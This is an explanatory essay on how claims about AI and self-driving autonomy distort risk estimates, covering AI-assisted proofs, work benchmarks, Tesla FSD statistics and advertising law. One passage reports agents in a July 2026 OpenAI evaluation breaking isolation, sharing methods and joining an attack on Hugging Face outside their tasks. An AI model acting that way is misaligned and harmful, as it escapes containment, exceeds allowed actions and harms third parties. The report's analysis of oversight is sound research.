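In September 2026, Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* announced that Claude had "worked largely autonomously over 11 days" to produce the first complete computer-checked proof of the theorem. Two months later, Martin and colleagues wrote that the work had relied on "direction from a researcher" and on Prove2Me, a platform for formalizing mathematics.

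The platform mattered a great deal. Claude's early attempts failed because the agents lost track of the project and stopped working together effectively. Prove2Me fixed this:

1. It kept a shared map that linked each statement to the smaller statements needed to prove it.
2. Any agent could split a statement into smaller ones.
3. Other agents could look up which unproved pieces were ready to work on.
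4. Each statement had its own file, so many agents could work at once without overwriting each other.

The agents did much of the splitting themselves, after people had designed a system that kept it orderly. Both descriptions can be true because Prove2Me is scaffolding. "Largely autonomously" is a reasonable description of the work during those 11 days, as long as readers know about the researcher and the platform.

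The November experiment removed both. The 1,000 agents used general-purpose tools and a shared database, and they needed a third as much output as the September team to write a proof a seventh as long. People still supplied a good deal in advance:

- 60 statements to prove, made up of the theorem itself and 59 milestones on the way to it
- the definitions those statements use, and a one-sentence sketch of the classical route
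- 47 smaller results that the September project had already proved
- a hierarchy of one lead agent and 999 helpers
- software that sent the lead 19 reminders of the time left, each with encouragement to continue

The 59 milestones already divided up part of the job, and a researcher had directed the project that produced the 47 earlier results. Martin and colleagues call their work a toy experiment. It is strong evidence that agents can organize and finish a very large, well-specified job without human supervision, though automated checks screened every command. The experiment gives much less reason to think they could have written the milestones. The 28.7 hours also exclude the engineering that made the run possible. When the team tried 100 agents on a single shared machine, more than half of the runs had to stop or restart for lack of computing resources.

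The classification of finite simple groups, a list of the basic building blocks of symmetry, was a much bigger project. The original proof fills about 15,000 pages, compared with 129 for Fermat's Last Theorem. Axiom's *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (2026) says that the company's engineers and mathematicians "directed swarms of dozens of AI agents" for 24 days. *The Classification of Finite Simple Groups, formalized in Lean*, by Cureton, Ilin and colleagues, includes the initial blueprint that people gave the agents and names 31 human contributors. The number of names doesn't show how many hours anyone worked, but it does show that the agents didn't convert the proof by themselves.

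The job also involved more than translation. The project found 34 noteworthy places where the published record needed repair, and the formal proof of one theorem had to take a different approach.

The formal classification runs to 43.1 million lines, which would take a person about 499 days to read at one line per second without sleeping. Lean checks those lines more reliably than a human reader could. People still have to make sure that the formal statement matches what mathematicians mean by the theorem, and that nobody has added an unproved assumption.

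In *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), Rubinstein, a mathematician at the University of Waterloo, explained why the formal statements match the hypotheses and scanned all 175,187 files for hidden assumptions. Lean's core program then accepted every file, and a second, independently written program found no errors in the parts the theorems depend on. Claude Code helped run these checks, but the verdict came from ordinary software that doesn't rely on a language model's judgment. Mowshowitz reports in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) that Lean's community has also verified the proof.

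People have the most work left in explaining the Riemann proof. Alpöge released it only as Lean code because a readable version did not yet exist, and intends to study the argument further before writing it up. Rubinstein has drafted a 265-page guide, with help from three AI systems, to present the argument in classical terms. The guide still depends on 13 intermediate statements that it does not prove outright. Plus Maths' *Jack Thorne on the proof of the Riemann hypothesis* reports that a Cambridge talk explaining the proof nearly overfilled the lecture theater.

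On October 6, 2026, OpenAI released 372 mathematical results. Aaronson (2026) wrote the next day, in *The Mathocalypse*, that people had apparently understood almost none of the proofs. The computer scientist Dana Moshkovitz, who had worked toward one of the results for many years, found the paper on it impossible to read without AI help. Moshkovitz asked OpenAI's model to state two of the central claims clearly, and it did so by combining passages from all over the paper. AI can therefore do some of the explaining too, though in this case a person had to know what to ask.

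Some of Lean's leading users see a danger in treating this last job as optional. In *How to Formalize All of Mathematics*, Avigad, Buzzard and colleagues (2026) support large-scale formalization, but they are deeply concerned by calls to do it as fast as possible and think a badly run effort would probably do lasting damage.

### Tests on whole jobs

Famous AI proofs are a poor guide to how much of an ordinary job AI can do alone. Mathematics suits AI unusually well because a computer can check the answer. Laboratories also rarely announce the problems their models failed to solve. Tests that give AI a fixed set of real jobs avoid this bias by counting the failures too.

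The Remote Labor Index gives AI agents freelance projects that clients had paid people to do. Evaluators judge whether a client would find the agent's result at least as good as the professional's. *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika and colleagues, October 2025) introduced the index and reported that the best agent succeeded on 2.5 percent of projects. In November 2026, Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* reported 41.3 percent for Claude Fable 5.2 and about 21 percent for two other leading models.

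An increase from 2.5 to 41.3 percent can turn an agent from a nuisance into a help, even if people still have to check everything. Suppose a project takes a person $D$ hours, reviewing the agent's attempt takes $R$ hours, and the agent succeeds with probability $s$. If a person redoes every failed project from scratch, the average human time per project is:

$$R + (1-s)D$$

The agent saves time only if $s$ is greater than $R/D$. With ten-hour projects and one-hour reviews, the break-even success rate is 10 percent.

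| Success rate | Human hours per project | Change from 10 hours |
|---|---|---|
| 2.5% | 10.75 | 7.5% more |
| 41.3% | 6.87 | 31% less |

In this example, the agent completed 41 percent of the projects, but the company would save only 31 percent of its staff's time because staff would have to check which attempts succeeded. Real savings could be larger, since people can often repair a flawed result, or smaller if the flaws are hard to spot.

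The research group Epoch AI has tested models on its own work, including graphic design and planning research projects. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) explain in *We tried to automate Epoch* that graders hold the models to the same standards as the group's staff. The tasks require a model to gather context and use tools, as an employee would. In the October 2026 round, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra led with an average of 65 percent.

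Hong (2026) reports on six models in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* The two newer models, Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, averaged 82 and 65 percent, but no model met the employee standard on any task. Two Claude models reached contractor level in analyzing a data center. The models tended to reuse existing ideas, settle for their first attempt and miss the most important findings. They also preferred their own work to better work by people, a serious weakness in an agent that must decide when it has finished.

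The graders behind the 82 percent score give partial credit, so a report that does most things well can score highly and still not be good enough to publish. The score therefore doesn't mean that Epoch AI could hand over 82 percent of its work. The Remote Labor Index gives no partial credit, and its 41.3 percent is a share of finished projects. The two results are compatible. The projects differ, and an experienced freelancer's client may accept work that a research group would send back.

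Even an agent with a perfect score on either test would have relied on people to choose each task, write the instructions and decide what a good result would look like. Of the six research jobs, these tests mainly measure executing, along with any planning and self-checking the agent must do to finish.

### What "AI writes most of our code" counts

Claims that AI writes most of a company's code usually refer to the share of lines or changes that AI produced. That share leaves out who decided what the program should do, who chose the design, how often people corrected the agent and who read the code before release. Anthropic's employees still intervened an average of 3.3 times per session in December 2025, and all the code from such a session could count as written by AI.

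Line counts also depend on how wordy the AI is. The September proof of Fermat's Last Theorem took 13 million lines, and the November proof of the same theorem took about a seventh as many. Alpöge's proof of the Riemann hypothesis shrank from 17 million lines to 76,000 within five days. If a company's employees write 100,000 lines and its agents write 900,000, the AI share is 90 percent. If the agents wrote equivalent programs in a seventh as many lines, their share would fall to 56 percent, even though everyone had done the same work.

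The company's definition can change the figure just as much:

- *Generated or kept.* An agent may write three versions of a function before an employee accepts one. Counting all three raises the AI share.
- *New or total.* AI may write 90 percent of this month's code and only a small part of a product that people have been building for ten years.
- *Written or edited.* If an employee rewrites a third of an agent's draft, the company may credit the whole file to AI.

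The share of a company's code that AI writes can also understate how much of the engineering AI does. An agent might spend an hour tracing a fault through a large program and then fix it by changing one line. It might also test or review a person's code without adding any lines.

A company could give a much clearer picture by reporting, for every 100 changes it released, how many an agent completed without an employee's edits, how many an employee read before release, how much staff time the changes took, and how many the company later reversed.

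## How do wrong accounts of autonomy distort estimates of risk?

Wrong accounts of autonomy usually make a system look safer than it is. People who credit a machine with its supervisor's work will expect it to be just as safe without the supervisor. People who wrongly believe that someone is supervising or containing a machine count on a safeguard that doesn't exist.

### Two unknowns in one crash rate

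Suppose a car's software makes $f$ dangerous mistakes per million miles, meaning mistakes that would cause a crash if nobody stepped in. The driver catches a share $h$ of them in time. The crash rate that outsiders can observe is:

$$f(1-h)$$

One crash per million miles is therefore compatible with very different cars:

| Dangerous mistakes per million miles ($f$) | Share the driver catches ($h$) | Crashes per million miles with a driver | Crashes per million miles without one |
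|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50% | 1 | 2 |
| 20 | 95% | 1 | 20 |
| 100 | 99% | 1 | 100 |

The three cars would have identical safety records until the company removed the drivers. Collecting more supervised miles would measure the crash rate more precisely, but it would not separate $f$ from $h$. In January 2026, Elon Musk said that Tesla needed about 10 billion miles of driving data to achieve safe unsupervised driving, according to Electrek. Tesla's cars passed that total with FSD (Supervised) in May. Those miles may be useful for training the software, but they can't show that it is safe without a driver supervising it.

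To estimate $f$, a company has to work out what would have happened if the driver hadn't stepped in. Counting takeovers isn't enough, because drivers often take over when the car would have handled the situation. Tesla does track takeovers. Reuters (2026) interviewed nine people who had labeled driving video for the company, and reports that screens in their Utah office displayed the miles between interventions, a figure that one of them said went "up and down like the stock market".

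The two unknowns are also linked. If Bainbridge was right that people supervise reliable machines badly, $h$ will fall as the software improves. Suppose an update cuts dangerous mistakes from 20 to 10 per million miles, and drivers relax and catch 90 percent of them instead of 95. The crash rate stays at one per million miles. If drivers catch only 85 percent, it rises to 1.5 despite the better software.

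### What Tesla's figures measure

The Next Web reports that Tesla's safety page lists one major collision per 5.3 million miles with FSD (Supervised) and one per 660,000 miles for the average US driver, which makes FSD look eight times safer. From July 2025, Tesla's finance chief and then its board chair told investors that FSD was ten times safer than a human driver.

Much of the difference comes from counting different kinds of crashes. Tesla counts a collision as major when an airbag or another single-use restraint deploys. Its figure for the average driver comes from federal data on crashes in which at least one vehicle had to be towed, and many of those crashes never set off an airbag. Marco Benedetti, a former NHTSA statistician, compared only airbag crashes for Reuters. The tenfold advantage, which covered both FSD and the simpler Autopilot, fell to about threefold.

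Tesla defends its use of the towing data as the closest match available in federal data. Another national database consists mostly of crashes that only damaged property, and a third covers only fatal crashes. But the towing data also records whether airbags deployed, so Tesla could have compared airbag deployments directly.

The age of the cars also matters. The average Tesla is 4.1 years old and the average US vehicle is 12.8, and most carmakers have added automatic emergency braking and blind-spot monitoring since the average US vehicle was built. The engineer Phil Koopman argues in *New Tesla FSD safety data* that FSD should be compared with a modern Tesla with FSD switched off. Tesla itself calls comparisons within its own fleet the most direct, and its evidence to European regulators, *Article 39*, contains the numbers for one. The table below combines the North American figures for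 its four classes of road from January to October 2025.

| Type of driving | Miles per major collision | FSD's advantage |
|---|---|---|
| FSD (Supervised) | 5.0 million | |
| Manual, older Teslas without active safety features | 0.85 million | 5.9 times |
| Manual, Teslas with active safety features | 2.0 million | 2.5 times |
| The same cars, adjusted to FSD's mix of roads | 2.5 million | 2.0 times |

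The last row corrects for where people use FSD. Highways made up 63 percent of FSD miles but 46 percent of manual miles in Teslas with active safety features. Those manually driven cars had almost five times as many major collisions per mile on local streets as on highways. A driver who turns FSD on for the highway and off in town therefore improves FSD's collision record even if FSD makes no difference to safety.

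An advantage of about two remains, and it is the best part of Tesla's case. FSD had a lower rate of major collisions than manual driving on every class of road, by 40 to 69 percent. The comparison covers 1.9 billion FSD miles and 382 major collisions, so chance is an unlikely explanation. Several other explanations are still open:

- *Easier miles.* Tesla acknowledges that it didn't control for traffic, weather, time of day or the difficulty of the situation. Drivers may turn FSD off in just the conditions where crashes are likely.
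- *Newer cars.* The FSD figures cover only cars with Tesla's Hardware 4 computer. Tesla describes no such limit for the manual group.
- *Late takeovers.* Tesla attributes a crash to FSD if the system was on within the previous five seconds, while NHTSA's reporting rule uses 30 seconds. To erase the advantage, roughly 350 of the 12,668 major collisions that Tesla counts as manual would have to belong to FSD. That would nearly double FSD's total, so the shorter window probably isn't the whole explanation.
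- *Missing crashes.* A severe crash can destroy the equipment that reports it. Koopman knows of several fatal crashes for which Tesla says it received no data.
- *People outside the car.* Tesla counts a minor collision only if the car's speed changes by at least 8 kilometers per hour within 0.15 seconds. If a two-ton car hits a 75-kilogram pedestrian at 50 kilometers per hour, it slows by only about 2. Unless a restraint also deploys, such a collision would count as neither major nor minor.

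Even if the twofold advantage is entirely real, it belongs to the car and driver together. On FSD's mix of roads, manual drivers had about 0.39 major collisions per million miles, and drivers supervising FSD had 0.20. For FSD alone to match the manual drivers, $f$ could be no higher than 0.39, which means the supervisors could be catching no more than about half of its dangerous mistakes:

$$h \le 1 - \frac{0.20}{0.39} \approx 0.49$$

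Some collisions, such as being hit from behind at a red light, are beyond anyone's control. If these made up half of FSD's total and were equally common in manual driving, the limit would rise to about two-thirds. If supervisors prevent 95 percent of avoidable collisions, FSD without supervision would be far more dangerous than a human driver.

In its submission to regulators, Tesla attributes its safety results to an "integrated safety approach" that includes driver monitoring and the driver's ability to take over, and makes no claim about FSD alone. But in November 2025, Musk showed shareholders a chart claiming "85% less crashes" and said that Tesla would let drivers text within a month or two if the statistics looked good. Six months later, Tesla still hadn't allowed it. The statistics depended partly on drivers who weren't texting. If texting cut the share of FSD's mistakes that drivers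 caught from 95 to 75 percent, the share they missed would rise from 5 to 25 percent, and crashes would increase fivefold.

The European evidence has similar limits. Tesla's engineers drove 793,000 miles with FSD in eight European countries without a major or minor collision that Tesla attributes to the system. At the North American rate for supervised FSD, that distance would produce about 0.16 major collisions and 0.5 minor ones, so the most likely result was no collisions. According to zecar, Tesla claimed in July 2026 that FSD was 5.2 times safer than manual driving in five EU countries, based on driving between April 10 and July 26. Owners may watch a system more closely in the first few weeks than they will after a year.

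### Removing the supervisor

We should learn more about $f$ from Tesla's robotaxis, since many now run with nobody on board to take over. In February, Fortune (2026) counted 14 crashes in an estimated 800,000 miles, or one every 57,000 miles. The service had relied mostly on safety monitors up to that point. Fortune calculated that the robotaxis crashed four to eight times as often as human drivers, depending on the baseline.

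That calculation repeats Tesla's error in the other direction. Federal robotaxi reports include contacts as slight as touching a parked SUV at 0.4 miles per hour. Tesla's definition wouldn't count that as even a minor collision, and few drivers would report it to anyone.

By the end of September, the robotaxis had driven nearly 2 million miles without monitors and had 24 reported crashes, according to Motorhead. That is about one every 83,000 miles, a lower rate than Fortune found earlier. The lower rate doesn't show that the monitors had been useless, because the software, cities and routes all changed over the year, remote staff could still help, and both totals are small. Comparing crash rates with and without monitors is still the right approach. If Tesla published the miles and the severity of each crash for both, on the same routes with the same software, outsiders could begin to estimate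 how many mistakes the monitors had been catching.

Waymo's safety record avoids the largest of these problems because it counts only miles driven without a human driver in the car. Reuters found that Waymo compares its cars with human drivers in the same cities and adjusts for road type.

### Blaming the nearest person

When a supervised system fails, the person supervising it often takes the blame. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish named this pattern in *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019). A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a collision to protect the people inside. In a *moral crumple zone*, a person with limited control over an automated system is held responsible for its failure, which protects the reputation of the technology and the company behind it. Elish's cases include the 1979 nuclear accident at Three Mile Island and the 2009 crash of Air France Flight 447.

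Wrong accounts of autonomy affect risk estimates as well as fairness. Suppose a car's software makes 20 dangerous mistakes in a million miles, and the driver catches all but one, which causes a crash. If investigators attribute the crash to driver error, they will record one human failure and no software failures, leaving out the software's 20 mistakes and the driver's 19 corrections. A regulator relying on that record would try to improve the driver rather than the software.

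Carmakers encourage this reading when they argue that the driver of a Level 2 car bears full responsibility. But Robertson describes an accident on Thanksgiving Day in 2022 in which a Tesla on San Francisco's Bay Bridge suddenly changed lanes and stopped, causing an eight-car pileup that injured nine people. The driver said that FSD had malfunctioned. The claim was plausible, since Tesla owners had sent NHTSA 354 complaints about unexpected braking over nine months. If the claim was right, the dangerous maneuver was over within seconds, and the driver could have done little except accelerate again.

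In other cases the driver clearly deserves some of the blame. Robertson also cites the prosecution of a driver whose Tesla ran a red light, allegedly on Autopilot, and killed two people in another car. An attentive driver can often stop at a red light even if the software doesn't. A reasonable test of blame is whether a typical attentive driver would have had time to notice and correct the mistake.

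Courts don't always leave the blame with the driver. In 2025, Tesla lost a $243 million verdict over a Florida crash in which a car on Autopilot killed a 22-year-old woman and severely injured her boyfriend. Tesla has appealed.

### Checks that exist on paper

A safety assessor may also overestimate how much a human check reduces risk. If the assessor assumes that a reviewer catches 90 percent of an agent's errors, but the reviewer approves nearly everything and catches 10 percent, nine times as many errors will get through as the assessment predicts.

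The Dutch vehicle authority, RDW, had to judge such a check when it approved FSD (Supervised) after more than 18 months of testing. RDW's *Explanation of the type approval of FSD Supervised* concludes that the system is at least as safe as other driver assistance systems "owing to the continuous and strict monitoring of the driver". RDW also states that a car with FSD (Supervised) is not self-driving, so the approval avoids the confusion in Tesla's marketing. Its safety finding still depends on how well the monitoring works.

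Tesla's evidence on driver monitoring is mixed. Over two months in late 2025, FSD made 513 million lane changes in North America. In about 13 million of them, or 2.5 percent, the car had warned the driver to look at the road or hold the wheel within the previous seven seconds. Tesla takes the low percentage as proof that drivers are highly attentive, but a lenient monitor would also produce few warnings. Tesla also asked European regulators not to require the car to hold back a maneuver when it detects an inattentive driver, so a warning wouldn't necessarily delay a lane change.

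Tesla also tracked where drivers looked before about 28,000 lane changes in Europe. With FSD on, about 92 percent made at least one relevant check, compared with 91 percent of manual drivers when moving left and 81 percent when moving right. A glance at the car's touchscreen counted as a relevant check. The study used Tesla's engineering drivers, though the company says drives by people without such training gave consistent results. The study is decent evidence that supervisors keep looking around, but they must do more than look to catch a mistake.

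The European Transport Safety Council objected in *Questions on RDW's Approval of Tesla FSD Supervised* (2026) that FSD Supervised seemed to go beyond even the forthcoming international rules for hands-off driving. The most useful missing figure is how often ordinary owners, after months of use, correct a dangerous mistake in time.

### From a demonstration to a forecast

Forecasts go wrong when people assume that a system will soon do everywhere what it has done once. In July 2025, a month after Tesla's robotaxi service opened in Austin, Musk predicted that it would reach half the US population by the end of the year. In May 2026, Tesla had about 50 robotaxis in Austin.

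The demonstrations had depended on work that a forecaster couldn't see. Former employees told Reuters that before Tesla unveiled the Cybercab at a film studio in October 2024, staff drove the route every night for weeks, from 6 p.m. until dawn, and labelers spent hundreds of hours marking curbs and road lines on the video. They also said that the Utah labeling staff doubled to about 300 in the half-year before the Austin launch, and that most of its projects were meant to make the launch go smoothly. If they are right, each new city may need a lot of human preparation, which a forecast based only on the Austin rides would leave out.

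Tesla says that its Full Self-Driving (FSD) software could save more than 32,000 lives a year in the United States. Safety researchers told Reuters that the estimate assumes Teslas with FSD would replace every vehicle in the country, including freight trucks and motorcycles, and be at least seven times safer than the vehicles they replaced.

People can make the same mistake when they forecast job losses. In *GPTs are GPTs* (2023), Eloundou and colleagues estimated that language models could affect at least a tenth of the tasks of about 80 percent of US workers. That figure measures what the technology could speed up, and the paper doesn't predict when employers will adopt it. Reading the figure as a forecast of job losses assumes that employers will adopt the technology and cut jobs as a result.

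The freelance projects in the Remote Labor Index show how much those steps matter. In the earlier example, an agent that succeeded on 41.3 percent of them saved only 31 percent of the staff's time. If a quarter of clients used the agent, the total saving would be about 8 percent, so a forecaster who treated the test score as the economy-wide saving would overestimate it by a factor of about five.

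Forecasts can also be far too low. The best agent had succeeded on 2.5 percent of those projects in October 2025, and anyone who treated that score as a lasting limit was badly wrong 13 months later. Musk's prediction failed, but a forecast that Tesla's robotaxi fleet would stay tiny would also have been wrong. The fleet had passed 1,300 cars by December 2026, according to the crowd-sourced tracker cited earlier.

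### When nobody is supervising

A system can have more autonomy than its label suggests. In December 2022, German police tried to stop a Tesla on the Autobahn with horns and sirens. The car kept going at about 110 kilometers per hour for 15 minutes while the driver lay in a reclined seat with eyes apparently closed. Although this was officially supervised driving, the car covered about 27 kilometers with $h$ close to zero, and a safety estimate that assumed an attentive driver would have been wrong for that whole distance.

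Software agents can gain autonomy in the same way, without any change to the product. Suppose an agent makes a harmful error in 5 percent of its tasks, and supervisors catch 90 percent of the errors in the tasks they watch. If a company leaves 10 percent of 1,000 tasks unattended, 9.5 errors go uncaught on average. If its employees grow more confident and leave 40 percent unattended, 23 do. A deployment overhang carries this risk because users can close the gap at any time, and a regulator who looks only at new models won't see it happen.

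The most serious known case involved containment rather than supervision. In July 2026, OpenAI ran a cybersecurity evaluation in which each agent should have worked in isolation. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files with one another. About 700 of them later took part in an attack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. They seem to have done so mainly to learn how the evaluation was scored. Agents joined in even though they recognized that the attack was outside their assigned tasks.

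Wijk and Cotra work for METR, and Greenblatt, of Redwood Research, was a contractor for METR. They spent six days at OpenAI. The roughly 1,300 transcripts they had contained far more text than they could read, so they relied heavily on AI agents, which were often unreliable. OpenAI could redact their report, but they state that it removed nothing important to their conclusions apart from the redactions they point out. The exact counts are uncertain, but the main finding doesn't depend on them.

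Wrongly believing that the agents were isolated can lead to a large underestimate of risk. Suppose each of 1,200 agents has a 0.1 percent chance of finding a way around a restriction by itself. If the agents are isolated, an average of 1.2 will get past it. If they can share what they find, there is a 70 percent chance that at least one succeeds and all 1,200 can then use the method, which raises the average to about 840. An evaluator who tested agents one at a time would miss nearly all of this risk. The investigators found that the agents reached milestones together that they could not have reached alone.

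The incident is weak evidence about how often agents will behave this way, because OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of them and given them hacking tasks, some of which the test's developers had accidentally made impossible. An agent that files invoices has less skill and less reason to attack anyone. But the failure happened at a leading laboratory during a test of dangerous abilities, where the case for strict isolation was strongest. According to Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026), laboratories can no longer guarantee that agents will stay inside their test environments, and researchers doubt that better security controls alone will solve the problem as agents become more capable.

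### The dispute over hype

Critics of AI disagree about which error does more damage to policy. In the 2021 essay *You're Doing It Wrong*, the historian of technology Lee Vinsel coined the term "criti-hype" for criticism that depends on the hype it attacks. Such a critic accepts a company's promises, recasts the promised benefits as dangers, and so helps persuade the public that the product works. Vinsel argues that this distracts from the problems technologies already cause.

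In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor distinguish progress in AI methods from the applications people build with them and from adoption, which they expect to take decades in many important areas. They favor policies that make society more resilient over drastic measures against a hypothetical superintelligence.

Other researchers worry more that governments will wait too long. In *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress* (2024), Bengio, Hinton and colleagues argue that AI could advance very quickly and that existing institutions are not ready for it. On this view, dismissing a claim as hype is risky because governments need years to hire experts and write rules, so they can't wait until the evidence is beyond doubt to start.

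Events since 2025 strongly support the complaint about undeserved trust. Tesla's board chair repeated the tenfold safety claim at the meeting where shareholders approved a pay package worth up to $1 trillion for Musk. Inflated figures can mislead drivers too, and the AAA experiment found that even accurate material made people overestimate a car's abilities when its tone was optimistic. NHTSA is poorly placed to correct such claims because it has crash counts but can't turn them into rates. It doesn't require companies to report how far their vehicles drive, as Senators Markey and Blumenthal complained in a June 2026 letter (Senator Markey's office, 2026).

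The evidence that hype diverts attention from present harms is weaker. In May 2026, NHTSA had four active investigations into FSD and Autopilot, including one into cars that ran red lights or turned into oncoming traffic. Officials were therefore able to examine ordinary failures while Musk talked about full autonomy. They might have done more without the distraction, but there is no way to check. Vinsel's warning applies best to critics who accept a company's timetable. A critic who warned in 2025 that robotaxis were about to put most US taxi drivers out of work would have helped publicize Musk's prediction.

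The case against dismissing AI progress has also become stronger. AI helped prove the Riemann hypothesis and went from failing nearly all the freelance projects in one test to completing two-fifths of them. Hidden workers at Presto and false figures from Nate were good reasons to distrust those companies, but they were almost no evidence of how fast the leading models would improve.

Narayanan and Kapoor can fairly reply that these are achievements in proofs and tests, and that adoption has been slower. Business agents still depend heavily on people, and no model met the standard Epoch AI sets for its own employees on any task. The distinction between test results and adoption is a good guide to jobs and economic growth, which depend on how widely people use a system. It offers less reassurance about accidents and attacks. The agents that attacked Hugging Face were running in a developer's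 own test, so the attack didn't depend on adoption.

Bengio, Hinton and colleagues propose that governments write strict requirements in advance, which would take effect if AI reached specified capabilities and relax if progress slowed. Officials could then act without first settling how fast AI will advance or whether a company's forecast is right, but they would need reliable and timely measurements of AI capabilities. Requirements that applied only to products on sale would not have covered the agents OpenAI was testing in July 2026.

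## What do laws require companies to say, and how can a claim be checked?

Laws in California, Britain and China restrict what carmakers may call a driver-assistance system, and US rules against deception apply to claims about any AI product. But very few laws require a company to disclose how much human help its product receives. People checking a claim therefore have to rely on other sources, such as crash reports, program code or activity logs, each of which can omit some of the human work.

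### What carmakers may call their systems

In 2022, California barred carmakers and dealers from naming or marketing a Level 2 feature in a way that would lead a reasonable person to think it makes the car autonomous. They must also give buyers a notice that names the feature and explains its functions and limitations, at delivery or when a software update adds it. A violation counts as misleading advertising, and the state's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) can suspend a company's license for it. AGORA, a database of AI laws, reproduces the text in its entry *California (2021-2022) SB 1398*.

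The DMV was already investigating Tesla when the legislature passed this law. The investigation concerned the names "Autopilot" and "Full Self-Driving Capability" and a statement on Tesla's website that the system was designed to make trips "with no action required by the person in the driver's seat".

An administrative law judge heard the case in July 2025 and found both names misleading, according to Electrek's *FSD false advertising case*. "Autopilot" was ambiguous, and a reasonable person could conclude from it that the car didn't need their constant attention. "Full Self-Driving" was "actually, unambiguously false". Tesla had argued that no reasonable person would take that name literally. It also said that the website statement described its plans, but the judge noted that the statement was in the present tense.

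The judge proposed suspending Tesla's licenses to make and sell cars in California for 30 days. That December, the DMV adopted the findings but reduced the penalty, according to the California DMV's *DMV Finds Tesla Violated California State Law* (2025). It put the manufacturing suspension on permanent hold and gave Tesla 60 days to address its use of the name "Autopilot" before the DMV would suspend the dealer license. Buyers got no money back because the amount of their losses was not established in the case.

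On February 13, 2026, Tesla sued to overturn the decision, saying it had "wrongfully and baselessly" labeled the company a false advertiser, as quoted in Gizmodo's *Tesla Goes After California DMV, Suing Over False Advertising Decision*. Four days later, the California DMV's *Tesla Takes Corrective Action to Avoid DMV Suspension* (2026) announced that Tesla had stopped using "Autopilot" in its California marketing and would keep its licenses.

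Oddly, Tesla dropped the name that the judge considered ambiguous but kept the words that the judge considered plainly false, adding "(Supervised)" after them. The DMV accepts that this addition tells drivers they must supervise the car. It may not be enough, because drivers in the AAA experiment who knew they had to pay attention still overestimated what the car could do.

Britain's rules are stricter. The *Automated Vehicles Act 2024* makes it an offence to use restricted terms to market a vehicle that the government has not authorized as self-driving. A broader offence covers any commercial communication likely to confuse road users about whether such a vehicle can drive itself safely and legally. Each offence carries up to two years in prison, an unlimited fine, or both, and company directors who consent to an offence are also guilty of it.

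The UK government chose the restricted terms in July 2026, after respondents to a consultation strongly supported restricting them, according to *Automated vehicles* (2025), a page from CCAV, the government's center for automated vehicles. The terms are "automated", "automated driving", "autonomous", "autonomous driving", "drive autonomously", "drive itself", "driverless" and "self-driving". The ban should take effect on January 7, 2027. *New Restrictions on Advertising Self-Driving Vehicles in the UK* (2026), a guide by the law firm Morgan Lewis, explains that advertisements can still legally use "automated" and "autonomous" for a single feature, such as emergency braking, if they don't suggest that the whole car drives itself.

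"Full Self-Driving (Supervised)" would be hard to defend under these rules, because it contains a restricted term and the Act makes no exception for a qualifier in brackets. Using a different term may not help either. Connected Automated Driving's *New regulation to protect terms used to describe self-driving vehicles* reports that "robotaxi" and "AI driver" will fall under the confusion offence.

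For the confusion offence, the Act assumes that an unauthorized vehicle can't drive itself, so prosecutors won't need to prove it. The offences apply to conduct anywhere in the world. A post written in Texas could be covered if a business made it to promote a car, aimed it at drivers and could expect British drivers to see it.

The transport secretary enforces the Act and can ask a court for an injunction. Britain's competition authority can act faster under general consumer law, because it can order a company to stop a misleading claim and fine it up to 10 percent of its global turnover without going to court first. The marketing offences haven't taken effect, so nobody has yet tested them in court.

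In April 2025, the month after the fatal Xiaomi crash, China's industry ministry told nearly 60 representatives of carmakers that they could no longer advertise driver assistance as "smart driving" or "autonomous driving". Reuters, which had seen a transcript of the meeting, reported this in *China bans 'smart' and 'autonomous' driving terms from vehicle ads* (2025). In a more general public statement, the ministry told carmakers to define the limits of their systems clearly and inform consumers without exaggeration, Xiao (2025) reports in *Chinese Regulator Forbids Carmakers From Overhyping Smart Driving Features*.

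That August, the ministry and China's market regulator published draft rules on naming and promoting driver assistance (Cheng, 2025, *China drafts rules to curb exaggerated marketing of assisted driving features*). The market regulator also said it will step up advertising inspections and investigate jointly with the ministry (China Daily, *China proposes tighter rules on marketing of assisted driving features*). It objects to performance claims that could encourage drivers to speed, too. From January 1, 2027, a mandatory safety standard will add requirements for data recording and user training (AutoTechInsight, 2026, *Mainland China issues mandatory standard for combined driver assistance systems*). Drivers can overestimate even a system with a modest name after a few easy trips, and training addresses this problem in a way that banning words can't.

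### Claims about other AI products

The United States has no equivalent list of banned words for AI agents or household robots. Regulators instead use general laws against deceiving consumers and investors.

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) enforces the ban on deceptive business practices and expects companies to have evidence for factual claims before they make them. In 2024 it brought a case against DoNotPay, which had advertised "the world's first robot lawyer". The FTC alleged that the company had never tested whether its product performed as well as a human lawyer. DoNotPay agreed to pay $193,000 and to stop making such claims without evidence. The same reasoning could apply to a vendor that advertises an autonomous accountant but has never measured how often people correct it.

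The SEC's case against Presto and the civil and criminal cases over Nate were based on what each company told investors about human work. In March 2024 the SEC also fined two investment advisers, Delphia and Global Predictions, a combined $400,000 for false statements about their use of AI. These laws can punish false statements, but they usually don't require companies to publish an intervention rate.

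Private lawsuits have been less successful against Tesla. In December 2025, the Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court in the western United States, upheld the dismissal of an investor suit over the company's self-driving claims. Among other problems, the investors had failed to identify a false statement they could sue over, according to *9th Circ. Tosses Tesla Investor Suit Over Self-Driving Tech* (Perera, 2025). US securities law protects many forecasts if the company attaches meaningful warnings, so a prediction that cars will drive themselves next year is much harder to challenge than a false figure for last year.

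In October 2026, the Ninth Circuit ruled that car buyers couldn't sue Tesla as a class for advertising that cars sold since October 2016 had all the hardware needed for full self-driving. Tesla had made the claim on its Autopilot page, which buyers didn't have to visit, so the plaintiffs couldn't show that everyone had seen it. Ehsan (2026), in *Tesla Just Won in Court*, points out that few people will hire their own lawyer to recover the price of a software package. The court did not decide whether the claim was true, and the case continues.

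### The Benavides verdict

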